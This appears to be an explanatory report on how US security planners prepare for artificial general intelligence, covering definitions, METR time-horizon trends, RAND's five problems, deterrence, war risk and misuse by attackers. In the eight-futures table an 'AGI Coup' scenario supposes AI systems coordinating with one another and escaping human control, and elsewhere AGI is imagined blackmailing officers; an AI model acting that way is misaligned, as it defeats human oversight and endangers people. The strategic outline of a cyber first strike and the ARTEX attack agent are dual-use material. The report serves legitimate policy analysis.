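# National security planning for artificial general intelligence in the late 2020s

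## What AGI means to security planners and why they plan for the late 2020s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level or superhuman ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed threshold for what qualifies. Since about 2024, a fair number of people who plan for wars, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies have treated the arrival of AGI within a few years as another possibility to prepare for. Most of them are American, and many work at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s and opened an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023.

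Most security planners claim only that AGI might come soon, and that a government that had given the possibility no thought would be in a bad position if it did. How well this argument holds up depends a good deal on how one defines AGI.

### Rival definitions

The definition above is roughly the one that Mitre (2025) gave to a subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The phrase "a wide variety" is vague, as RAND's researchers acknowledge. Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*.

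Other policy papers define AGI more strictly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* reserves the term for systems that match or surpass human experts in arbitrary domains, and treats systems that fall short as weaker forms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence, an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every domain that matters.

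An official looking at the evidence in December 2026 could reach three different estimates of how much time is left, depending on the definition of AGI. Under RAND's definition, the official could reasonably conclude that AGI is months away or already here, since the best models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks and are competent at a great deal else. Under the Foundation for American Innovation's definition, AGI has not arrived if models fall short of experts in even one domain, and they still do in several. Under the Marine Corps University definition, the official might conclude that AGI is years away, though the step from "as good as an expert" to "far better than everyone" could be short if AI speeds up its own development.

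In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) complains that definitions are "all over the map" and says that the excitement makes him suspicious. The complaint is fair, but planners can avoid much of the problem by planning for a particular capability. Mitre did this when he asked the senators what the government would do if a lab announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Planners can prepare an answer to that without first deciding whether the model counts as AGI.

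### Contingency plans and forecasts

A contingency plan sets out in advance the roles, triggers and options for responding to an event that may not happen, whereas a forecast gives the probability of the event. Writing a plan for AGI in 2028 is therefore different from predicting that AGI will arrive that year, though people often treat the planner as having made that prediction. Between the world wars, American officers kept a plan for war with the British Empire, War Plan Red, which hardly any of them expected to use.

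Unlike a forecast, a plan does not have to turn out accurate to be good. It has to help if the event occurs and not cost too much if it doesn't. Roughly, a plan is worth making when p × L > C, where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss the plan would avert, and C is the cost of planning. If the plan would avert a loss a thousand times its cost, any probability above one in a thousand is enough.

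L is the loss that the plan would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total loss from the event. A plan that wouldn't work has an L of zero, however severe the event. The size of a catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a preparation; someone also has to show that the preparation would help.

Planners usually describe near-term AGI as a contingency to prepare for. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop held by the Canadian think tank CIGI, concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including one in which someone develops AGI or superintelligence within five years. It did not say this future was the likely one.

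### The argument for planning now

Put as premises, the argument goes:

1. AGI is plausible before the end of the decade.
2. Its consequences for national security would be large.
3. Preparing for it takes longer than the warning would last.
4. So governments should prepare now.

Mitre's testimony describes AGI as plausible and its consequences as large. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports as a common finding of its research that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

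### Is AGI plausible this decade?

The most widely used evidence on timing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and times them. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's success rate. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is about 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

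*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March of that year. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's earlier set of tasks stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours, so METR added longer ones. With the longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on 20 November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

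Extrapolating from there is simple, but the results call for some caution. If the threshold that matters is a working month of human effort, about 167 hours, it is 2.6 doublings away, which at the current pace means September 2027. A working year, 2,000 hours, is 6.2 doublings away, or autumn 2028. If progress fell back to the old seven-month pace, the dates would be mid-2028 and mid-2030. All but the last of these dates fall in the late 2020s.

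But a time horizon is not a measure of AGI, and METR has been clear about that. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* there is a long list of cautions:

- The horizon measures difficulty. An agent with a 27-hour horizon does not work alone for 27 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.
- The people whom METR times come to each task cold, like a new hire. Someone who knew the project would be quicker.
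- Half the time is not very reliable. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and went either way on the rest.
- The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. Across all economically valuable work METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude.

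The last of these matters most. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two strongest available, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

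The writer Ramez Naam thinks this should push the dates back a lot. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the frontier as of 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

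That huge gap need not mean a long delay, because horizons double every few months. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if horizons on messy real work grew as fast as horizons on METR's tasks, they would be a year and a half behind. A factor of 133 would put them about two years behind. Naam also claims that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly, which is a more serious problem for late-2020s forecasts. OpenAI's rose far less from June to October than the extrapolations imply, and if that continues, the demanding kinds of AGI could slip well into the 2030s. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a growth rate, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible.

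METR's own trend looks solid by comparison. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of that size in the horizons shifts the dates by about four months. The doubling time might change if the more able people METR timed took the harder tasks, but this possible bias hasn't been tested.

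Some evidence also points to earlier dates. METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a leading developer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges that the findings strongly favour AI research being fully automated sooner, but only moderately favour a runaway acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

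This evidence supports the premise that AGI by 2030 is plausible. Rejecting it would require being nearly certain that progress on messy, judgement-heavy work will stay slow for several years, and nobody has data that would justify such confidence. This does not make AGI by 2030 likely. It may well be unlikely under the Marine Corps University definition, but the argument requires only that it be plausible.

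### Would the consequences be large?

Mitre lists five problems: decisive new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, nonexperts who can build dangerous weapons, AI systems that escape control, and instability as rivals race. It is hard to dispute that something on this list would matter a great deal if it happened, but how quickly the effects would come is open to dispute. In the same testimony, Mitre cites the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well matters more than being first to the breakthrough. Armed forces adopt technology slowly, so if most of AGI's effect comes through adoption, it will be large but gradual, and governments will get some of their preparation time after AGI arrives. The case for haste therefore depends heavily on the sudden dangers, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate.

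### Does preparation take longer than the warning?

Girven, also of RAND, worries about whether institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build. A rough comparison suggests he is right to worry. US agencies start work on a budget about eighteen months before its fiscal year begins. If the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold in that time.

The warning is also less complete than it looks, because officials who rely on public sources see only part of the evidence. METR publishes horizons only for public models and does not promise to cover all of them. It had unusual access for its study of Anthropic, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

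Governments seem to have had warning for years and been slow to use it, which strengthens the case for starting now. But early plans go stale. A response designed in March 2025 around models that could do an hour's work may be of little use against models that can do several days' work. Planning can also do harm. Mitre warns that nations' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself, so a government that visibly prepares for a rival's AGI may persuade the rival to hurry.

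These objections narrow the conclusion but don't defeat it. The argument supports planning that is cheap, easy to revise and useful under many futures, the sort of investment RAND calls "no regret". It does not by itself support costly measures that make sense only if AGI is close, because those require a forecast.

### Policy made in crises

Joel Predd argued in *Riding the Coming Wave* (RAND, 2025) that AGI policy will probably emerge more through crises than in advance of them. Chorev and Predd (2025) support this with historical examples in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back. Joe Biden wanted a "stable and predictable" relationship with Russia before Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case, policymakers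 could see the underlying forces but had not planned for the hardest form they might take.

Three cases picked because they were surprises cannot show how often governments are surprised. Governments sometimes do prepare in time, as when they and companies spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug before it could do much damage. But AGI has no known date, as that bug did, and no agreed threshold, so preparing for it is easy to put off. Predd's claim seems more likely right than wrong. If it is right, the useful thing to prepare is whatever officials would use in the first days of an emergency, and it helps to know who those officials are.

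### Who would decide

The National Security Council advises the US president on foreign and military policy. Its cabinet-level members meet as the Principals Committee to agree on what to recommend, usually with the national security adviser as chair and without the president. In RAND's crisis exercises, participants play the members of this committee.

The Pentagon (the Department of Defense) would fight any war and is a large buyer of AI. The intelligence community, made up of eighteen organisations including the CIA under a director of national intelligence, would have to find out how far foreign AI projects have got. One of the eighteen, the National Security Agency (NSA), is part of the Pentagon. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so a model that excels at breaking into computers matters to both jobs.

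The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a much smaller office in the Commerce Department, works with companies to evaluate their advanced models. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary arrangements for the government to see some models before release. In Congress, the House and Senate armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and write the annual defence authorisation act, which lawmakers can use to order the Pentagon to study or plan for something.

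Think tanks such as RAND have no authority over national security, but they have produced most of the public planning for AGI. They write papers, run exercises and testify.

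## AGI and the balance between states: decisive weapons, shifts of power and instability

The five problems in Mitre's Senate testimony come from a RAND paper that he and Joel Predd had published a month earlier, in February 2025. The Pentagon was starting on a new National Defense Strategy, and Mitre suggested using the list to judge how the strategy dealt with AGI.

Three of the problems concern relations between states. AGI might suddenly give one country a wonder weapon, RAND's term for a capability that decides a military contest. It might shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces and economies adopt it. And the race to build it might make war more likely. Progress on one problem can make another worse, as Mitre warned in a later talk. For instance, a government that hurries to build a wonder weapon before a rival does adds to the instability.

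How worried to be depends largely on whether there is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power from reaching a capability before rivals do. Without that advantage, wonder weapons are much less frightening, though leaders could still start a war because they wrongly believed it existed.

### A splendid first cyber strike

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists call a first strike splendid if it destroys the enemy's nuclear forces so thoroughly that nothing is left to hit back with. In the cyber version, the attacker's AI is so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that the enemy can't retaliate with a cyberattack of its own.

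Mitre gives the idea only a sentence. Spelled out, the attacker would have to do roughly the following:

1. Find the enemy's means of retaliation. These include the computers its hackers work from, the servers they route attacks through, and any access they have already planted in the attacker's own power grid or telephone networks.
2. Find a usable flaw in each target and get in.
3. Stay hidden until every target is covered. If the enemy discovers one intrusion it will look for others, and a routine software update can shut the attacker out.
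4. Disable everything at about the same moment.
5. Keep it disabled. Hackers with clean laptops and an offline copy of their tools could be back at work within days.

An AI equal to a million top programmers would be a huge help in finding software flaws, but less help against a server the attacker doesn't know exists or tools stored on a disconnected drive in a safe.

An attacker that must disable every target also needs a very high success rate against each one. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance against each, independently. The chance of disabling all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. For a 95 percent chance of total success, the attacker would need a 99.97 percent chance against each target. Assuming independence can understate the attacker's chances, since many targets may run the same software and share a flaw, although a single patch could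 then protect them all.

Even a perfect strike of this kind would prevent only cyber retaliation. The target country could still retaliate by other means, such as missiles, so the strike would decide a conflict only if the country chose not to use them or the attack disabled them too.

### What AI found in 2026

AI has become much better at finding weaknesses since Mitre testified. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites amid fears that attackers with AI would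 move faster than the repairs. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation five days after the fixes, though attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers.

This was the sort of shared weakness that a first striker would want. The people who found it happened to be defenders, and they told the maintainers. An intelligence agency might have kept it secret, and outsiders have no good way to know how many such flaws the agencies hold.

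AI also made progress against RSA, a common form of encryption that is secure only if it is very hard to split a large number into its two prime factors. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but it was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits using the company's Devin coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 using Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

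Keys of that size are old, and 2,048 bits is the usual minimum today. By the standard formula for the running time of the best published method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much as the 896-bit number. The records are therefore a concern for old equipment, which armed forces tend to keep for decades, but they don't threaten modern keys unless someone finds a much better method.

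All this makes the second step of the splendid strike look much easier than it did in March 2025, but it is weak evidence about the other steps. Nobody has shown that AI can keep hidden access to hundreds of military systems at once, let alone keep them all disabled.

### Could AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

A wonder weapon would matter most if it let one nuclear power attack another without fear of retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

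Fearon argues that a country with AGI could escape nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success.

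A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might avoid some of these difficulties, but the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender can also separate its command systems more strictly from other networks and use paper tables of random codes. Even a perfect missile defence could be bypassed in many ways. A country that could no longer rely on missiles might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Russia already has Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

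The obvious objection is that AGI might defeat these countermeasures too, perhaps by brainwashing or blackmailing the officers who run the command system. Fearon admits to having no answer to this, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in such a world. If planners can assume that AGI has any power physics allows, they have no sensible way to plan. Racing to get it first wouldn't make sense either, since nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

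Fearon's argument seems right, but it shows only that countermeasures exist, not that they would be ready. Fearon concedes that AGI could improve an attacker's odds while the defender's forces stay as they are, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. A new submarine takes years to build, but a government can put bombers in the air or move its mobile launchers within hours. An attacker would have to be extraordinarily confident that the defender would do nothing, because it would be risking its own cities.

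The argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and only when something vital is at stake. Fearon accepts that AGI held by only one side could greatly strengthen that side's conventional operations, at least for a while, if it found every enemy intrusion in that side's systems and disabled the enemy's command networks. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic. A few weeks' advantage could matter if China tried to knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. This is probably a better example than a nuclear first strike of where a wonder weapon might be decisive.

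### Slower shifts in power

AGI could also change the balance of power without any single decisive weapon. Mitre names three military contests that it might tip.

**Finding and hiding submarines.** A submarine survives by being hard to find. AGI could help its hunters combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and radar, but it could also help the submarine's owner produce convincing decoys. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon relies on, argues that decoys can make the hunters' calculations intractable for any computer. If submarines did become easy to find at sea, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, beyond the reach of antisubmarine forces.

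Armed forces have often had to choose between a few accurate, expensive weapons and many cheap, inaccurate ones. Good AI guidance would make the cheap ones accurate, which would favour whoever could build the most. Fearon guesses that better targeting would help defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground.

**Central and dispersed command.** A headquarters with AGI could read every report from the field and direct every unit, which favours central control as long as communications links last. If the enemy can jam or hack those links, capable AI in each unit is better because the units can fight on alone.

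In all three contests AGI could help both sides, so having it may matter less than using it well. Mitre's point that adoption matters more than invention comes from Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers, for example, but the United States and Japan did more to work out how to fight with them. Horowitz argues that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the military has to reorganise to use it. A rich military can therefore lose its lead to a poorer one that is more willing to reorganise.

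Fearon expects AGI to have its largest military effect if one country uses it to make its defence industry far more productive than any other's. That would take thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, which a better weapon design, such as one for a drone swarm, would not settle.

It is also unclear how much a stronger economy would help a country against a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. AGI could still bring a country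 great wealth and influence, but the wealth would be of limited use for taking territory from a nuclear power.

### What is a lead worth?

Suppose one country reaches a given level of AI six months before another. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leader could handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as its rival could. At the older seven-month pace, the ratio would be 1.8. Faster progress therefore makes each month of lead more valuable. But the ratio stays the same unless the leader's progress accelerates, as it might if its AI did more and more of the research. Most arguments for a lasting first-mover advantage depend on that acceleration.

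A lead in models also has to become a lead in something that people can use:

lead in use = lead in invention + (rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time)

If the United States invents a military technology six months before China but takes five years to equip its forces with it, and China takes four, China will have it in service six months before the United States. If both countries can deploy the technology within a month, as they might with a hacking tool, the United States keeps its lead of about six months.

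Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan regard AI as transformative, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they write that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the progress of capabilities will. They say many AI chief executives hold the opposing view, which they call technological determinism, that superintelligence will obliterate such bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

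If they are right about armed forces as well as society at large, a six-month lead in invention won't usually be worth much. The think tank CNAS reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to apply it to valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that might not work at all. RAND has argued that countries or firms that lose the race to advanced AI could do better in the long run if the winners suffer more disruption and the losers manage the risks well.

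States that are behind in developing AGI can also steal it from the leader. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects other states to stay close behind the United States because AI companies are far from ready to keep out sophisticated government hackers. A state that stole an AGI system would still need enough computing power to run it. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first, which suggests that CNAS thinks a state in second place could still catch up.

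The argument that bottlenecks will slow AGI's effects is weakest for cyberattacks. A few hundred people in an intelligence agency can use a new hacking tool without waiting for society or the rest of the armed forces to reorganise. Where reorganising is needed, AGI might do some of it, and wars tend to speed up adoption, as the war in Ukraine did with drones.

A first-mover advantage lasting months seems plausible in cyberspace, and perhaps in a conventional war that depends heavily on computers. Permanent dominance seems much less likely, at least over a rival with nuclear weapons. If so, planners have good reason to harden command systems and check that the armed forces can fight without their networks, but much less reason to accept large risks to reach AGI a few months early.

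### Eight futures

Planners can also work around these disagreements by asking what would have to be true for each outcome. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) sketched eight futures for RAND. After reviewing the literature, they drafted scenarios, tested them with 26 experts and former policymakers, and revised them. The experts disliked treating AGI as something the United States simply wins or loses, and kept returning to how many actors would have it. The resulting eight futures pair each of four outcomes with either many developers or one leader.

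| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.** AGI favours neither attack nor defence. The United States and its allies adopt it quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips. | **The New '90s.** AGI favours attack, so the US government takes direct control. Others trail by more than a year. |
| US adversaries gain | **Cold War 2.** The United States and China build roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. | **Authoritarian Advantage.** AGI suits centralised states. China spreads its influence while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. |
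| Both lose power | **The Wild Frontier.** AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals. | **The AGI Coup.** AGI systems built by a few companies coordinate with one another and escape human control. |
| AGI development halts | **The Corked Bottle.** An AI accident leads to a treaty restricting development. | **Mushroom Cloud Computing.** China fears permanent decline and risks war, perhaps over Taiwan. |

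Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the grid does not imply that each has a one-in-eight chance. They drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on and watch for signs that one is failing.

The grid is most useful for comparing neighbouring futures. The coalition of democracies turns into the New '90s mainly if AI proves better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, which makes spreading it widely look too dangerous. The events around PHP are relevant because AI found the flaws, people rushed to install the fixes, and nobody knew which would be faster. Cold War 2 turns into the Wild Frontier if AGI becomes cheap enough that export controls on chips no longer matter. An official could track both conditions without knowing when AGI will arrive.

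The Authoritarian Advantage scenario fits Horowitz's view well. In it, China gains its influence by using AGI throughout its economy and government, whether or not it was the first to invent anything.

The bottom row is less convincing. In the Corked Bottle, the United States and China both sign the treaty but secretly keep funding powerful AI, so development slows but doesn't stop. Mushroom Cloud Computing includes a reason China might start a war but little detail on how the war would end AGI development. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario depends on an assumption that controlling a few key points in the supply chain would be enough to hold back a rival. If that assumption were wrong, the attacker would still face a rival with AGI after fighting a war.

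### How a mistaken belief could start a war

A country might attack a rival's AI programme because it feared what the rival was about to become. To see when this might look attractive, let p be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if left alone, and L the loss it would then suffer. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and W the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile when

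p × s × L > W.

This inequality depends on what leaders believe, not on how close the rival really is to AGI. If they think the loss would be ten times as bad as a war and that an attack has an even chance of working, attacking looks worthwhile once they are more than 20 percent confident that the danger is real.

In the Perry World House volume, the RAND strategist Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe and expect about AGI matters more for stability than how fast it actually approaches. RAND's own exercises offer a hint of this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Real officials would face the same temptation with more at stake.

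Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into three strategies, which fit the inequality quite well. A country can protect its data centres and researchers, which lowers s. It can threaten retaliation, which raises W. Or it can reassure the rival through openness or a share of the technology, which lowers p or L. Protection is expensive, since an attacker can look for whatever has been left exposed, and threats work poorly if nobody can prove who carried out the attack. Cheap attacks are an especially awkward case. When W is close to zero, as it may be for some hacking and sabotage, even a tiny chance of success can make an attack worth trying. (Some strategists want to turn the threat of sabotage into a deterrent of its own.)

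A deliberate attack may still be unlikely. Mueller notes that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first and then copy it, expecting to put it to better use. In that case an attack would destroy the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. Fearon thinks leaders would rarely see enough benefit in a nuclear first strike to justify the risk, and worries more about a crisis already under way, in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

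Brundage is more pessimistic. The Cold War powers had years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and set up ways of talking to each other, whereas with AI the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to one another and escalate before any person can intervene. The idea is modelled on the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Mueller says that wars don't start by accident and that the historical evidence for this is strong. It probably is, but it comes from armed forces that waited for a person's order, so it is much less reassuring about forces that act without one.

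Brundage blames much of this danger on the pace of competition, while Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, blames uncertainty. Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which each state's attempts to protect itself frighten the others. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other's intentions and went through repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. On this view, the dangerous time with AGI is the uncertain period before it arrives. A faster race would shorten that period, provided rivals could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help further by letting governments simulate how an opponent would interpret their moves.

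The argument depends mostly on the condition that rivals can follow one another's progress. Kreps admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off. The amount Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its research also suggests that openness will be hard to achieve. If rivals can't see each other's progress, going faster just gives them less time to find out whether their fears are justified.

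Brundage proposes that the leading countries agree on safety standards and verify compliance, partly by tracking the computing power that frontier AI needs. Vaynman and Volpe, in the same volume, think ordinary arms control won't work because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. That could make one side less likely to mistake a civilian system for a weapon. It would do less to reduce the risk of preventive war, because the AI a rival fears most may be a general-purpose model in a company's data centre, correctly labelled as civilian.

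## AGI and threats from non-state actors: dangerous know-how for nonexperts and AI systems beyond control

The two remaining problems on RAND's list don't require a hostile government. AI might help untrained people build dangerous weapons, or an AI system might escape human control and become a threat itself. Threats of retaliation help restrain governments, but they may do little to deter a terrorist who expects to die or a program with copies in a dozen countries.

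### Knowing how to build a weapon and building one

AGI might act as a "malicious mentor", as Mitre put it to the senators, by explaining the specific steps a nonexpert would have to take. Unlike documents in a library, a mentor can answer questions and correct misunderstandings. Mitre added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.

An attacker generally has to choose a feasible design, understand it, get the materials, make the weapon and use it. A mentor helps most with choosing and understanding the design. It can't supply materials, and suppliers and the police may notice someone trying to buy them. Making the weapon takes practical skill, and a mentor can diagnose a failed attempt only from what the attacker can describe or photograph. AI agents could do some of the remaining work, which is one reason Mitre thinks the barriers are falling.

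Wider access to knowledge can raise the risk a lot even if weapons stay just as hard to build. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a weapon, one in ten can learn how, and one in a thousand of those can do everything else. The expected number of weapons is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.1. If AI lets nine in ten learn how, the expected number rises to 0.9. This probably overstates the effect, since people who could have learned without help are also likely to be better at the practical work. But easy access to the knowledge might tempt more people to try.

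### Evidence from biology

Judging by written tests, AI has been able to give good advice in biology for some time. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

Beginners in a real laboratory got much less out of such advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five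 individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval runs from a modest hindrance to a large benefit, so the trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The trial also took place in summer 2025, so a repeat with today's much stronger models would be more informative.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harm in which the company disrupted operations between December 2025 and August 2026. But a developer sees only how people use its own models, so it would miss anyone running an open model on a private computer. Planners should probably treat AI help with biological weapons as plausible and growing, though nobody has shown that it gets a novice through the laboratory work. Checks on who buys dangerous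 materials make sense either way, because AI advice is little help in obtaining them.

### The autumn 2026 cyberattacks

Someone who knows how to make malicious software needs little else to make it, because the plan, the materials and the weapon are all code. An AI agent that can explain an attack can often carry it out.

ARTEX is a free tool that a Chinese security engineer released in July 2026 for authorised testing of computer defences. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX uses a language model to split it into steps, run hacking tools, read the results and choose what to do next. It can attack many targets at once. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August, and it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. In one campaign, thieves took personal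 information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Most of the attackers' copies that researchers examined ran on cheap Chinese models, which did not visibly refuse requests presented as security testing.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*) and thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. They also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders for now, though future versions may be harder to detect.

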